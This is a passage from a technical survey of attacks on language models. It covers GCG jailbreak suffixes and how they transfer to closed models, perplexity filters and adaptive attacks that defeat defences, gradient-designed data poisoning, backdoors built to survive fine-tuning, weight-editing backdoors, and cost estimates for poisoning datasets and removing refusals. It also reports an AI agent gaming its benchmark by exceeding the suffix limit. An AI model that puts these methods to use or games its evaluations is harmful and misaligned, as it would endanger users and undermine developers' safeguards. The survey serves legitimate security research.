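The agent mostly recombined published ideas. When it started with only GCG and internet access, its best loss on the random-token task was 2.12, compared with 0.12 when it had the whole library. Late in one run, it also cheated by lengthening the suffix beyond the limit and searching for lucky random seeds. Both lowered the loss on the training request but didn't help on new requests. The researchers regard the results as a lower bound on what such agents can do.

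Dividing a search's steps differently can also make it much more successful. *Breadth Beats Depth* (Xiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) ran several short GCG searches and continued only the most promising, instead of running one long search. With the same total of 500 steps, this raised the success rate on Llama 2 7B from 43.7% to 78.7%.

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) casts doubt on whether the gradient helps GCG. It tests attacks on agents that handle email, banking, travel and chat. The attacker plants text where the agent will read it, and succeeds if the agent takes a specific unauthorised action, such as sending an email. On two of the four sets of tasks, standard GCG succeeded against Qwen3-4B about 25% of the time, while a version that proposed swaps at random instead of using the gradient succeeded about 33%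 of the time. Across all the tasks, a method in which GPT-5 wrote and revised ordinary sentences succeeded 44.6% of the time, compared with 23.0% for GCG, and didn't need access to the weights.

These findings are compatible with *Claudini*. The gradient predicts the effect of large changes poorly, as the whale example shows, and how much it helps depends on the rest of the search. Hofer and colleagues tested standard GCG, while the agents in *Claudini* improved on the best of GCG's many successors.

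### Transfer to models with hidden weights

An attacker who lacks a model's weights can search for a prompt on an open model and hope that it also works on the target. Zou and colleagues searched for suffixes using Vicuna and Guanaco, two families of open chat models, then tested them on commercial models of the time with 388 new requests.

| Target | No suffix | Best of three suffixes | Any of four suffixes succeeds |
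| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

Like Pass@k, the last column makes each suffix look stronger than it is. The PaLM 2 figures overstate their strength even more, because each request got eight attempts. Zou and colleagues suggest that the GPT models were especially vulnerable because Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's answers. If so, the results partly reflect an unusually close match between the source and target models.

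Results from 2026 conflict sharply. *Beyond Suffixes* (Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan, 2026) tested transfer between five open models with about 7 billion parameters each, and the table includes two of its model pairs.

| Model used for the search | Target | Success rate | Study |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 80.5% | Xiao and colleagues |
| Llama 2 7B | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 56.7% | Xiao and colleagues |
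| Llama 2 7B | Gemma 7B | 7.2% | Xiao and colleagues |
| Llama 2 7B | Vicuna 7B | 73% | Eddoubi and colleagues |
| Vicuna 7B | Llama 2 7B | 0% | Eddoubi and colleagues |
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-32B | 36.0% | Hofer and colleagues |
| Qwen3-4B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.7% | Hofer and colleagues |
| Qwen3-4B | GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Under 2% | Hofer and colleagues |

Some of the conflict comes from differences in the tasks. Xiao and colleagues needed only a harmful answer, whereas Hofer and colleagues needed an agent to carry out an exact action. The results also depend on how success is counted. Eddoubi and colleagues counted a success if the tokens worked either before or after the request. The Llama 2 suffixes succeeded on Vicuna 73% of the time by that measure, but only 24% of the time when placed only after the request.

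A high success rate may also reflect a model that seldom refuses harmful requests. Xiao and colleagues report 93.2% on a Mistral 7B chat model, but an unmodified model from the same line already answered most of the harmful requests in the BackdoorLLM benchmark, though those requests were different.

These differences don't fully explain the results. *TAO-Attack* (2026) also asked for harmful answers and reached an 82% success rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo with a suffix found on Vicuna, but its rates were low on GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini models older than the one Xiao and colleagues attacked. The choice of source model may account for this, since suffixes found on Llama 2 transferred unusually well in Eddoubi and colleagues' tests.

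*Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) partly explains why some suffixes transfer, using the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues found in models' activations. Suffixes that push activations further away from this direction are more likely to transfer, and suffixes are less likely to work on requests that align strongly with it. The researchers tested the second claim by rewording requests, and success changed as they had predicted.

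Searching for too long can also make a suffix less effective on other models. Zou and colleagues found that transfer rose during the first half of a search and then declined as the suffix began to fit quirks of the source models. A similar pattern appears when attackers reuse a suffix on new requests. In *AnchorRep* (2026), suffixes with a high final loss, which looked like failures, worked on 71.3% of other requests, compared with 46.3% for those with a low loss, but the test covered only 15 suffixes. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) examined more than 1,000 suffixes, each found for one request, and the strongest worked on between 20% and 60% of the other requests.

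Even a small change to the weights can stop a suffix from transferring. *Snare* (2026) reports that suffixes found on base models never worked on the same models with a LoRA adapter added. That result may depend on what the adapters had learned, since Hofer and colleagues' suffixes still worked on much larger models in the same family.

Keeping the weights private therefore protects against gradient search, but unevenly, and it doesn't stop attacks that need only queries. When GPT-5 wrote the planted text to attack another copy of GPT-5, under 5% of attempts succeeded, but for 30% of the task pairs, at least one of 24 attempts worked. None of these transfer tests included a model released after 2025.

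### Detecting improbable text

GCG's suffixes usually look like gibberish, so a provider can use a language model to measure each prompt's perplexity, which rises with the average loss per token, and reject prompts above a threshold. A short suffix can still get through if the rest of the prompt is long. Suppose an ordinary request has 100 tokens with an average loss of 3, and a suffix has 20 tokens with an average loss of 10. The perplexity is about 20 for the request, 22,000 for the suffix and only 65 for the two together. Filters therefore also score short stretches of text separately.

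A perplexity filter blocks text with high perplexity, meaning text to which a language model assigns low probability. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), from Google DeepMind, reports that such a filter worked extremely well against a search that produced unreadable text, but poorly against one that produced readable text. The filter adds little computation, because a model computes these probabilities anyway. But code, web addresses and mathematics also have high perplexity, so the filter may block legitimate messages.

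An attacker can make the filter much less useful by penalising improbable text during the search. *AutoDAN* (2023) describes prompts with a perplexity of 12, while the median for ordinary users' prompts was 126. The filter would have had to reject over 90% of ordinary prompts to bring the attack's success rate below 60%. However, requiring fluent text also weakened the attack, so AutoDAN succeeded less often than GCG when there was no filter. The suffixes in *Logit-Gap Steering* (2025) had a median perplexity of 23, against 29,885 for GCG's.

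Fluent attacks can be even less conspicuous in specialised text. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) tested whether perplexity could identify malicious documents planted in the collections that a model searches for answers. The measure was AUC, the chance that a random malicious document has higher perplexity than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The AUC was 0.548 on general questions, 0.760 on questions that combine several documents and 0.197 on financial ones. The malicious financial documents tended to be more fluent than the genuine ones, so a perplexity filter would have tended to reject the genuine ones.

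Text with low perplexity can still look abnormal. *FLRT* (2024) found prompts that one model scored as fluent but people would regard as nonsense. Asking a model whether a text is readable can catch some of these. In *Adversarial Decoding* (2024), this check separated one method's fluent output from real documents with few false alarms, while a perplexity filter raised many. The same paper also presents a method for generating readable harmful documents, so the readability check has limits too.

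### Defences against attackers who adapt

A defence can look strong only because nobody has designed an attack against it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences with attacks adapted to each one. Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Against two defences that add instructions or markers to the prompt, as few as 1% of a fixed set of attacks succeeded, compared with more than 95% of adapted ones. Three of the four detectors that screen text for attacks failed more than 90% of the time, and the fourth failed 71% of the time.

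Gradients played a small part in Nasr and colleagues' results. They call current gradient attacks unreliable and generally recommend methods that work on the text directly, such as having a language model rewrite the prompt and keeping the best versions. They also ran a contest with more than 500 participants. On a subset of the tests, their automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while at least one participant succeeded on each one. They still consider detectors useful for blocking unsophisticated attackers.

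Meta-SecAlign failed against both text-based and gradient-based attacks. Its reported attack success rate was 2% for a fixed set of attacks on agents, but Nasr and colleagues' text-based search reached 96%. The gradient methods in *Claudini* reached 100% on an easier task. *Claudini* argues that developers should test every new defence against attacks that an AI agent has designed for it. By that standard, a low success rate for ready-made suffixes is weak evidence that a defence works. For example, the defence proposed in *AnchorRep* blocked every suffix in one test, but the researchers had found those suffixes by searching on Mistral-7B. An attacker with a copy of the protected model could run the search on that model instead.

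## Using gradients to design poison or choose which weights to change

GCG changes only the prompt, but attackers can also use gradients to alter the model itself, either by rewriting poisoned examples until training on them has the desired effect or by working out how to change the weights. In an ordinary backdoor attack, the poisoned examples usually contain the trigger, so a developer who suspects a particular trigger can search the data for it. To avoid detection this way, an attacker needs examples that teach a behaviour without showing it.

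### A training run inside the attacker's problem

Suppose the attacker chooses a set of poisoned examples, P, and the victim trains on P together with the clean data. The victim ends up with

θ(P) = the weights that minimise the training loss on the clean data and P

and the attacker wants the P that minimises

attacker's loss = loss on the target behaviour, computed with the weights θ(P)

Designing poison is a two-level problem because testing even one change to one poisoned example requires repeating the victim's whole training run. Computing an exact gradient would require backpropagating through every step of that run, which is impractical for a large network.

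Attackers therefore simulate only a few training steps, but even this can take a lot of computation. MetaPoison, an attack on image classifiers, simulates two steps on each of 24 models. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) calculated in *Witches' Brew* that it used as much computation as about 8,900 ordinary passes over the training data.

With a single simulated step, the problem becomes much simpler. Let g_poison be the gradient of the training loss on the poisoned examples and g_target the gradient of the attacker's loss. A step with learning rate η changes the attacker's loss by roughly

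−η × (g_target · g_poison)

so the best poison has a gradient that points the same way as the attacker's. GradShield, the filter for fine-tuning services, computes almost the same product to find examples that weaken refusals. An attacker can use it to write them.

### Poison that never mentions the trigger

In *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020) applied the one-step approximation to text. They started with examples that contained the trigger phrase and had the attacker's label, then replaced tokens until none of the phrase's tokens remained. As in GCG, they used the gradient to shortlist replacements, then tested them. An attacker wouldn't have the victim's weights, so they averaged the gradients over several models they had trained themselves.

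The main test used RoBERTa, a model often used to classify text, fine-tuned to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative. The attacker wanted it to classify any review that mentioned a certain film as positive. With 50 concealed examples in a training set of about 67,000, the model misclassified 49% of negative sentences about the film. With 50 examples that named the film, it misclassified all of them. Accuracy on other reviews fell by at most 0.1 percentage points in either case.

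Text generation was harder to influence. After fine-tuning on about 50,000 online comments and 150 concealed poison examples, a language model wrote negative text about a certain phone almost 20% of the time.

Optimisation therefore made the poison harder to find but less effective. Many of the concealed examples were not fluent English, but they were still hard to pick out because many genuine reviews are oddly written too. When Wallace and colleagues ranked the training examples by perplexity, the 622 most improbable ones included only 18 of the 50 poisoned examples.

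### Gradient matching

Geiping and colleagues simplified the problem further by comparing only the directions of the two gradients:

alignment = (g_target · g_poison) / (‖g_target‖ × ‖g_poison‖)

Here ‖g‖ is the length of a gradient, and g_poison is the sum of the gradients of all the poisoned examples. The alignment is 1 if the gradients point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The formula ignores the gradients' lengths, which vary too much during training to match.

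Suppose a model has two weights, and an example that openly shows the target behaviour has the gradient (3, 4). A poisoned example with gradient (3, 0) has an alignment of 9/15, or 0.6, and one with gradient (0, 4) has an alignment of 16/20, or 0.8. The two poisoned gradients add up to (3, 4), so the pair has an alignment of 1. A training step on both moves the weights exactly as the open example would, although neither poisoned example matches it alone.

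The team used this method to make image classifiers mislabel one chosen photo, for instance an otter as a dog. They slightly changed the pixels in correctly labeled photos of dogs until the gradients aligned. The search needs only the poisoned photos and one trained classifier, which an attacker can download. On ImageNet, a standard collection of more than a million photos, the search took less than four hours of processor time, compared with an estimated 500 days for MetaPoison. When the team altered 0.05% of the photos, the attack succeeded on 80% of newly trained classifiers.

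The attacker aligns the gradients at one set of weights, but the victim's weights change during training. Geiping and colleagues proved that the attacker's loss keeps falling if the gradients stay aligned and the training steps are small enough. They also found that the alignment stayed positive on average in a poisoned classifier.

Details of the victim's training can still weaken the attack. On a smaller image collection, success fell from 100% to 32.5% when the victim randomly shifted and cropped the images during training, a common practice. It recovered to 91% when the attacker simulated the same changes. In another test, poison the team designed on one type of network worked 45% of the time on that type and 8% of the time on a less similar one. The attack therefore depends heavily on the attacker knowing the training procedure, an assumption that Fendley and colleagues found in many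 poisoning papers.

### Planting a secret during pretraining

*Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues, 2026) uses gradient matching to plant a behaviour in a language model during pretraining. The method is meant for a dataset owner who wants to prove later that someone trained a model on the dataset. The owner invents a secret prompt of 256 random tokens and a secret response of up to ten tokens. An attacker could use the same method to plant a harmful response.

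The researchers first trained a clean model and computed the gradient that would train it to give the secret response. They then searched for texts whose combined gradient pointed in the same direction, using the same softened tokens that GBRT uses to search for prompts. They scattered repeated copies of these texts through the pretraining data, so that the copies made up 0.003% of the tokens, and trained new models from scratch.

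To check for the secret, they gave each model the prompt and counted how many response tokens were among its 20 most probable predictions. An unpoisoned model would include any given token about 0.04% of the time. For five-token responses, the rate was 20% in a model with 135 million parameters, 80% with 360 million and 100% with 1.4 billion. The rate didn't change after further training on a billion clean tokens from the same sources. In the largest model, the probability of matching this well by chance was less than 1 in 10⁵⁵.

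These odds make the method a powerful test of whether a model saw the data, but they don't measure how often an attack would work, because a token can be among the top 20 predictions without the model ever writing it. The rate also varied, and was 25% rather than 80% in another experiment with the 360-million-parameter model and the same share of poison. The 25% rate hardly changed when the researchers quadrupled the clean data and kept the poison at about 150,000 tokens, which is further evidence that the amount of poison matters more than its share.

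Bouaziz and colleagues describe the planted behaviour as absent from the training data, which is true in the sense that no poisoned text contains the secret prompt followed by its response. But the sample of poison in the paper repeatedly contains what appear to be pieces of the response, up to three tokens in a row. The search seems to have produced these pieces because repeating parts of the response is a good way to match its gradient.

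Inserting the secret openly worked best, as plain poison did for Wallace and colleagues. The optimised texts worked much better than handmade ones that disguised the secret by scattering pairs of prompt and response tokens through random text.

The attacker doesn't need an exact copy of the victim's model. Poison designed on the 1.4-billion-parameter model worked better on the smallest model than poison designed on a model of that size. The poison also kept some of its effect when the victim's model used a different tokenizer.

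### Triggers that survive fine-tuning

Someone who publishes a finished model controls its training and has no need to hide the poisoned examples. The risk for this attacker is that users will fine-tune the model and weaken the backdoor. Cui, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, present P-Trojan, which tries to prevent this by optimising the trigger. It searches for the trigger that maximises

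alignment = (g_backdoor · g_clean) / (‖g_backdoor‖ × ‖g_clean‖)

where g_backdoor is the gradient for giving the attacker's response when the trigger is present, and g_clean is the gradient for answering ordinary prompts from the same task correctly. To save computation, the attacker takes both gradients with respect to the last layer's activations instead of all the weights. Ordinary fine-tuning then plants the backdoor. If the two gradients point the same way, users who later train the model on that task also strengthen the backdoor.

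The researchers planted backdoors that made three small models give a stock refusal to film reviews containing the trigger. They then fine-tuned the models on clean reviews, then on mathematics and programming. They compared their method with plain poison with a rare-token trigger, a trigger optimised only for success at release, and *BadEdit* (2024), which edits the weights directly. The table gives the attack success rate at release and after all the fine-tuning.

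| Method | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama 3.2 1B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain poison | 100% → 10% | 46% → 0% | 87% → 2% |
| Trigger optimised for success at release | 100% → 15% | 100% → 17% | 100% → 29% |
| BadEdit | 69% → 51% | 53% → 52% | 49% → 55% |
| P-Trojan | 100% → 99% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |

Cui and colleagues summarise this as two to four times the success of earlier methods. In the table, P-Trojan's final success rate is about twice BadEdit's. It is roughly ten times the rate for plain poisoning in the smallest model, and far more than ten times in the other two. But plain poisoning was a weak baseline, because it worked less than half the time on Qwen2.5-1.5B even before any clean training.

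P-Trojan's near-perfect success rates also depend on how the user fine-tunes the model. The last round of fine-tuning included clean film reviews, which people sometimes add so that a model doesn't forget an earlier task. Without them, success in Qwen2.5-1.5B fell to 67%. This fits the theory, because the backdoor relies on training that preserves the task it was aligned with. The attacker therefore has to guess a task that users will want to keep. The method worked equally well when the researchers chose school mathematics as that task.

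A user might also notice that something was wrong. After all the fine-tuning, the backdoored Qwen2.5-1.5B solved 41% of school mathematics problems, against 59% for a model without a backdoor, though the other two models showed no such loss. The attacker also can't choose the trigger, because the search does, so the publisher in the hospital example couldn't use the name of a drug and would need some way to get the optimised tokens into the patient notes.

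Li and colleagues describe a backdoor by Gloaguen and colleagues that stays inactive until the user fine-tunes the model. This is again a two-level problem, but the attacker chooses the released weights rather than the training data. The attacker simulates a user's fine-tuning and adjusts the original weights so that the backdoor appears afterwards, while keeping the released model's output close to normal. TAR simulates fine-tuning in a similar way to protect a model. The attack worked without knowledge of the user's data, but its success dropped sharply when the user's task conflicted with the planted behaviour. The experiments covered only models with up to 3 billion parameters.

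### Editing the weights directly

An attacker who has the weights can also plant a backdoor without a training run. BadEdit adapts knowledge editing, a technique for changing a fact in a model by altering a few weights. It treats part of a layer as a lookup table in which a list of activations k, the key, goes in and another list v, the value, comes out. If W is the grid of weights, then v = Wk. In the simplest case, the edit that makes the trigger's key k* produce the attacker's value v* is

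change to W = (v* − Wk*) k*ᵀ / (k*ᵀk*)

where k*ᵀ is k* written as a row. Suppose a layer has two inputs and two outputs and initially returns whatever it receives. The trigger's key is (0, 1), and the attacker wants the output (5, 1). The formula changes a single weight from 0 to 5. The key (1, 0) still gives (1, 0), but (1, 0.1) now gives (1.5, 0.1), because it slightly resembles the trigger. To limit such side effects, BadEdit includes clean examples in the calculation. It also uses several keys for one trigger, since the backdoor has to work in many different sentences.

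BadEdit needs only about 15 examples. Li and colleagues report that in the original experiments, on models from GPT-2-XL to Llama 2 13B, the attack had high success rates and the backdoor survived later fine-tuning. The attack was much weaker when they repeated it on three newer base models, counting only texts that the model had classified correctly and that didn't already belong in the attacker's chosen category.

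| Model | Accuracy on film reviews | Attack success | Accuracy on news topics | Attack success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 61.7% | 20.7% | 28.7% | 0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 49.9% | 1.7% | 32.3% | 40.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 81.9% | 10.9% | 51.5% | 0% |

Guessing would be about 50% accurate on the reviews and 25% on the four news topics. The Llama models were barely doing the tasks, so their success rates, including the 40%, mean little. The Qwen3-4B results are better evidence that the attack has weakened.

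The reason is unclear. Li and colleagues suggest that newer models are deeper, so later layers dilute an edit made to only two layers. But the models they tested have 16, 28 and 36 layers, fewer than GPT-2-XL's 48 or Llama 2 13B's 40. The choice of layers or other design differences could matter more. An attacker who tuned the method for a new model might do better.

Cui and colleagues found higher rates for BadEdit, including 49% at release in Llama 3.2 1B. They may have counted successes on texts for which the attacker's answer was correct, which could explain part of the gap. In a task with two possible answers, an unedited model would then give the attacker's answer about half the time. This could also explain why the rate stayed near 50% however much they fine-tuned the models.

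### Whether optimisation is worth the extra access

Optimisation offers little to an attacker who can only supply data. It requires a model similar to the victim's, which the attacker sometimes has to train first. The first version of the pretraining paper, *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025), listed the computation this takes as a limitation. The resulting text is also easy to filter. In the researchers' own test, a standard quality classifier rated every poisoned text as low quality. A pipeline like Olmo 3's, which drops the lowest-scoring pages, would probably discard most of them.

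Simpler methods can also hide a behaviour. Clarke and colleagues used lists of numbers, with no German in them, to train student models to answer in German. Making the lists required only queries to a copy of the student's original model. Hu and colleagues' declarations state the attacker's rule openly, but they are ordinary prose, which is more likely to pass a quality filter. Gradient-designed poison mainly suits an attacker who knows the victim's training procedure well and expects someone to search the data for the trigger.

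Publishers of models are much better placed to use gradients, because they already have the weights and control the training. Optimisation requires only computing time, and it addresses their main problem, which is that users may train the backdoor away. P-Trojan is therefore the more practical threat, although Cui and colleagues tested it only on models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and a very simple target behaviour. A publisher may not need to optimise anything, because unoptimised poison can sometimes survive later training too, as Hu and colleagues' command backdoor did.

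## Estimating what each attack costs

An attack can cost little but take effect slowly, or it can be quick but possible only for someone who already has the weights. A fair comparison therefore requires measuring documents, computation, money, time and access separately. It also requires identifying who pays, because in some attacks the victim pays most of the cost.

### Counting operations

Computation is usually counted in operations, meaning single additions or multiplications. In a forward pass, each weight takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token. The backward pass takes about twice as many operations, because it computes gradients for both the activations and the weights. This gives two rules of thumb:

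forward pass ≈ 2 × weights × tokens

training ≈ 6 × weights × tokens

The rules leave out the compute used to compare tokens with one another, which can be substantial for long texts. For models that use only some of their weights for each token, the rules count only those weights.

We convert operations into money by assuming that a rented processor performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second and costs $3 an hour. Real rents and efficiencies can easily differ from these figures by a factor of three. On these assumptions, 10¹⁸ operations take about 40 minutes and cost about $2.

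### Poisoning a pretraining run

Hu and colleagues trained their largest model, which had 4 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens. This takes 6 × (4 × 10⁹) × 10¹¹ = 2.4 × 10²¹ operations. At the assumed price, that is about 1,700 processor-hours, for which the victim pays about $5,000. If 0.1% of the tokens are poisoned, the victim spends about $5 of this on training on them.

If a developer trains on 20 tokens per parameter, doubling the model's size quadruples the training cost. Training Llama 3.1 405B on 15 trillion tokens took about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, or $76 million at the same price. The attacker's cost need not grow with the model if the number of poisoned documents required stays constant, as Souly and colleagues found for simple behaviours.

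The attacker pays for writing the documents and getting them into the training data. Hu and colleagues had a commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, write theirs. For the poison that stated a rule in prose, they combined 20 subject areas, 500 topics in each and 50 styles, which gives 500,000 possible documents. At 200 tokens each, these total 100 million tokens. If the provider charges $15 per million tokens written, the text costs $1,500, plus a charge for the instructions sent with each request. The smallest dose that left any trace of the backdoor, 2,500 documents, would cost $7.50. An attacker could also run an open 7-billion-parameter model, which needs 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations to write all 500,000 documents. This would cost $3 in theory and perhaps $30 in practice, because generating text uses processors inefficiently.

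Placing the documents could cost much more than writing them. In Graf and colleagues' tests, about 4% of the comments planted on pages with comment sections survived text extraction and filtering. At that rate, an attacker would need to post 12.6 million comments to get 500,000 documents into the data. If each comment costs one cent to post, the total is about $126,000, more than eighty times the cost of the writing. For 250 documents, it is $63. The one-cent price is a guess, and websites would probably notice millions of comments, but the number of documents clearly affects the attacker's total cost far more than the price of text does.

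A careful attacker might also want to test the poison on a model of their own, which costs $5,000 per attempt at this size. Hu and colleagues' main experiment covered three model sizes, two triggers, two kinds of document and three random seeds, so they pretrained 36 poisoned models. By the rule of thumb, that took 4.5 × 10²² operations, or about $95,000, which is far more than it cost to write the poison. An attacker who skips the test saves money but has to wait months for someone to crawl the pages and train on them, without knowing whether the poison will work.

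### Fine-tuning compared with a prompt search

Fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on 250,000 tokens, for instance 1,000 examples of 250 tokens each, takes 6 × (7 × 10⁹) × 250,000, or about 10¹⁶ operations. The assumed processor finishes in 26 seconds, for 2 cents. The early experiments on removing refusals used even fewer examples, between 10 and 340.

The cost grows in proportion to the number of weights, tokens and passes over the data. Ten passes cost 20 cents, or $2 on a 70-billion-parameter model. Training an adapter cuts the 6 in the formula to about 4, because the original weights need no gradients of their own. It saves much more memory than computation. Full fine-tuning commonly needs about 16 bytes per weight, or 112 gigabytes for the 7-billion-parameter model, while the weights alone take 14 gigabytes. Loading the model, testing it and repeating failed attempts all take longer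 than the 26 seconds of training, so anyone who rents by the hour will pay at least a few dollars.

Searching for a single prompt takes more computation than fine-tuning. A GCG search of 500 steps, with 512 candidates per step, tests 256,000 candidates. If each test covers 60 tokens, the search runs 15.4 million tokens through the model, which takes 2 × (7 × 10⁹) × 15.4 million, or about 2 × 10¹⁷, operations. The backward passes add less than 1%. The search takes 9 minutes and costs 45 cents, about twenty times as much as the fine-tuning. It produces one prompt, which may not work.

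This estimate depends on the length of the text. Adding a system prompt of 600 tokens would make the search take eleven times as much computation, unless the program stores its calculations for the unchanging part. If the 60 tokens include a request of 20, storing the calculations for the request cuts the computation by a third. Halving the number of candidates halves the computation but may produce a worse prompt.

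Published budgets are similar. *Claudini* allowed 10¹⁷ operations per attack on an 8-billion-parameter model and 10¹⁸ on a 70-billion-parameter one. Each budget covers 6 to 7 million tokens by the rule of thumb, a little under half as many as in the example. Inventing a better search method took surprisingly little computation. For the attack on OpenAI's safeguard model, the agent had 10¹⁵ operations per trial, so its 100 trials used about 10¹⁷ in total, a third of what the researchers then allowed for each final attack. That total doesn't include the fee for running the agent.

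Failed searches also cost money, so

cost per working prompt = cost per search / success rate

A working prompt costs 90 cents if 50% of attempts succeed and $22.50 if 2% do. A suffix that has to work on 25 requests at once costs up to 25 times as much to find as one optimized for a single request, or about $11, but the attacker can reuse it on new requests. By comparison, fine-tuning that costs 2 cents can make a model answer many kinds of harmful requests.

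Removing the refusal direction is even cheaper. Running 256 instructions of 50 tokens through the model takes about 2 × 10¹⁴ operations, a sixtieth as many as the fine-tuning example. Choosing the best of many candidate directions takes more forward passes, but even a thousand times as many operations would cost only about 40 cents. Halloran found that the cheaper method doesn't necessarily produce a worse model.

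The table puts the four estimates side by side.

| Attack | What the attacker supplies | Operations | Computing time and price | Who pays for computing | Access needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poisoning the pretraining of a 4-billion-parameter model | 500,000 documents | 2.4 × 10²¹ | 1,700 hours, $5,000 | Victim | Pages that the developer will collect |
| Fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model | 1,000 examples | 10¹⁶ | 26 seconds, 2 cents | Attacker | Weights or a fine-tuning service |
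| Measuring its refusal direction | 256 instructions | 2 × 10¹⁴ | Under a second, under 1 cent | Attacker | Weights |
| Searching for one prompt | A request and a target reply | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 9 minutes, 45 cents | Attacker | Weights of the target or a similar model |

### The price of a place in a dataset

An attacker can sometimes buy control of items in a training set for much less than a cent each. Many image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images from those addresses. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, pointed out that some domains on these lists have expired, so anyone can buy them and choose what later users download. At July 2023 prices, $60 a year would buy control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 41,000 images at 0.15 cents each.

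The table shows what $1,000 would buy. The last column multiplies the share by the size of the dataset. The shares are lower limits.

| Dataset | Released | Share on expired domains | Share buyable for $1,000 | Images buyable for $1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 4.51% | 0.61% | 600 |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 1.04% | 0.08% | 2,600 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 0.71% | 0.05% | 200,000 |
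| COYO-700M | 2022 | 1.51% | 0.10% | 750,000 |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 0.29% | 0.01% | 230,000 |

Carlini and colleagues stress that older datasets are easier to poison, because more of their domains have expired and an attacker can buy a larger share of the data. But large recent datasets give an attacker many more poisoned examples for the same money, and for language models the number of poisoned examples seems to matter more than their share. COYO-700M was vulnerable on the day of its release, because its makers had spent nearly a year collecting it and some domains had already lapsed.

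To test whether a small purchase would be enough, the team trained an image model on a local copy of LAION-400M with 1,000 poisoned images, 0.00025% of the total. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen image 60% of the time. In a second test, it made the model label a chosen image as unsafe more than 90% of the time. At the average price, 1,000 images would cost $1.50, but the attacker can't change the captions and so needs images whose captions already suit the attack. The team budgeted $1,000 for this.

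They also bought six expired domains from each of ten datasets, logged the requests and returned only error messages. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They found no sign that anyone had exploited the weakness in the two datasets they checked. Six of the ten datasets now let users verify that an image hasn't changed, but three datasets released after the team's warning don't offer this check.

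These prices don't apply directly to language models. Common Crawl stores the pages themselves, so buying a domain after a crawl doesn't change that snapshot. The attacker would have to own the domain before the crawl and get its pages past the filters. Wikipedia is free to edit, and Carlini and colleagues showed that an attacker can predict when the official snapshot will copy each article, so a malicious edit has to last only minutes.

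### Reported prices for altering a model

In 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals by fine-tuning it on ten examples, for less than $0.20 on OpenAI's service. Lermen and colleagues, the same year, had a budget of less than $200 for removing refusals from Llama 2-Chat models of up to 70 billion parameters. The thousandfold gap is a poor measure of how hard the models were to change, because the lower figure is the fee for one small job and the higher one is a ceiling for training several models, one of them large.

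The attack still seems practical against newer models. In August 2026, researchers at the University of Waterloo and the nonprofit FAR.AI reported that they could defeat the safeguards of all 21 open-weight models they tested (University of Waterloo, *Tests raise fears open AI models could be 'used at scale for harm'*, 2026).

Planting harmful behaviour is cheap too. *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* (Priyadarshini, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the security researcher Katie Paxton-Fear poisoned an open-weight model in about an hour for under $100. She lectures at Manchester Metropolitan University and is a security advocate for Semgrep, which makes tools for finding flaws in code (TechNews, *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人*, 2026). According to *Доверяете коду от искусственного интеллекта* (Antipov, 2026), Paxton-Fear first trained the model to write code in a different style,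 which it kept using even when told to go back. She then needed only ten examples to make it regularly write code with a flaw that could let an outsider run commands. The flaw also appeared in subject areas that the examples hadn't covered. She found larger models easier to change than small ones.

Ten examples of ordinary length cost a tiny fraction of a cent to train on, so most of the money must have gone on renting machines, earlier attempts and testing, or on a much larger model than the one in the example above. The price also excludes her expertise. Antipov gives no success rate and describes no narrow trigger, and a flaw that appears regularly is easier to catch than one triggered only by a particular date. A well-hidden backdoor may need many more examples; Pallakonda and colleagues' date-triggered one needed at least 750. Even 1,000 examples cost only 2 cents per pass on a 7-billion-parameter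 model, so the extra data would hardly change the price.

The blogger slabb reports in *The quietest backdoor runs on your own GPU* that the security company ProjectDiscovery spent under $50 to put a backdoor in a 7-billion-parameter model. Running as a coding agent, the model behaved normally until a trigger phrase made it steal credentials.

AI agents can now replace some of the expertise that an attack requires. Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *TrojanMaxxing*, had Claude agents plant backdoors in five small vision-language models, which take images and text as input. The agents edited the weights directly, without training or gradients, and designed faint changes to images as triggers. The triggers worked 93% to 100% of the time in the models that screen images for harmful content, and 78% to 100% of the time in those that read text from images. A safety filter stopped one of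 the six runs on the screening models.

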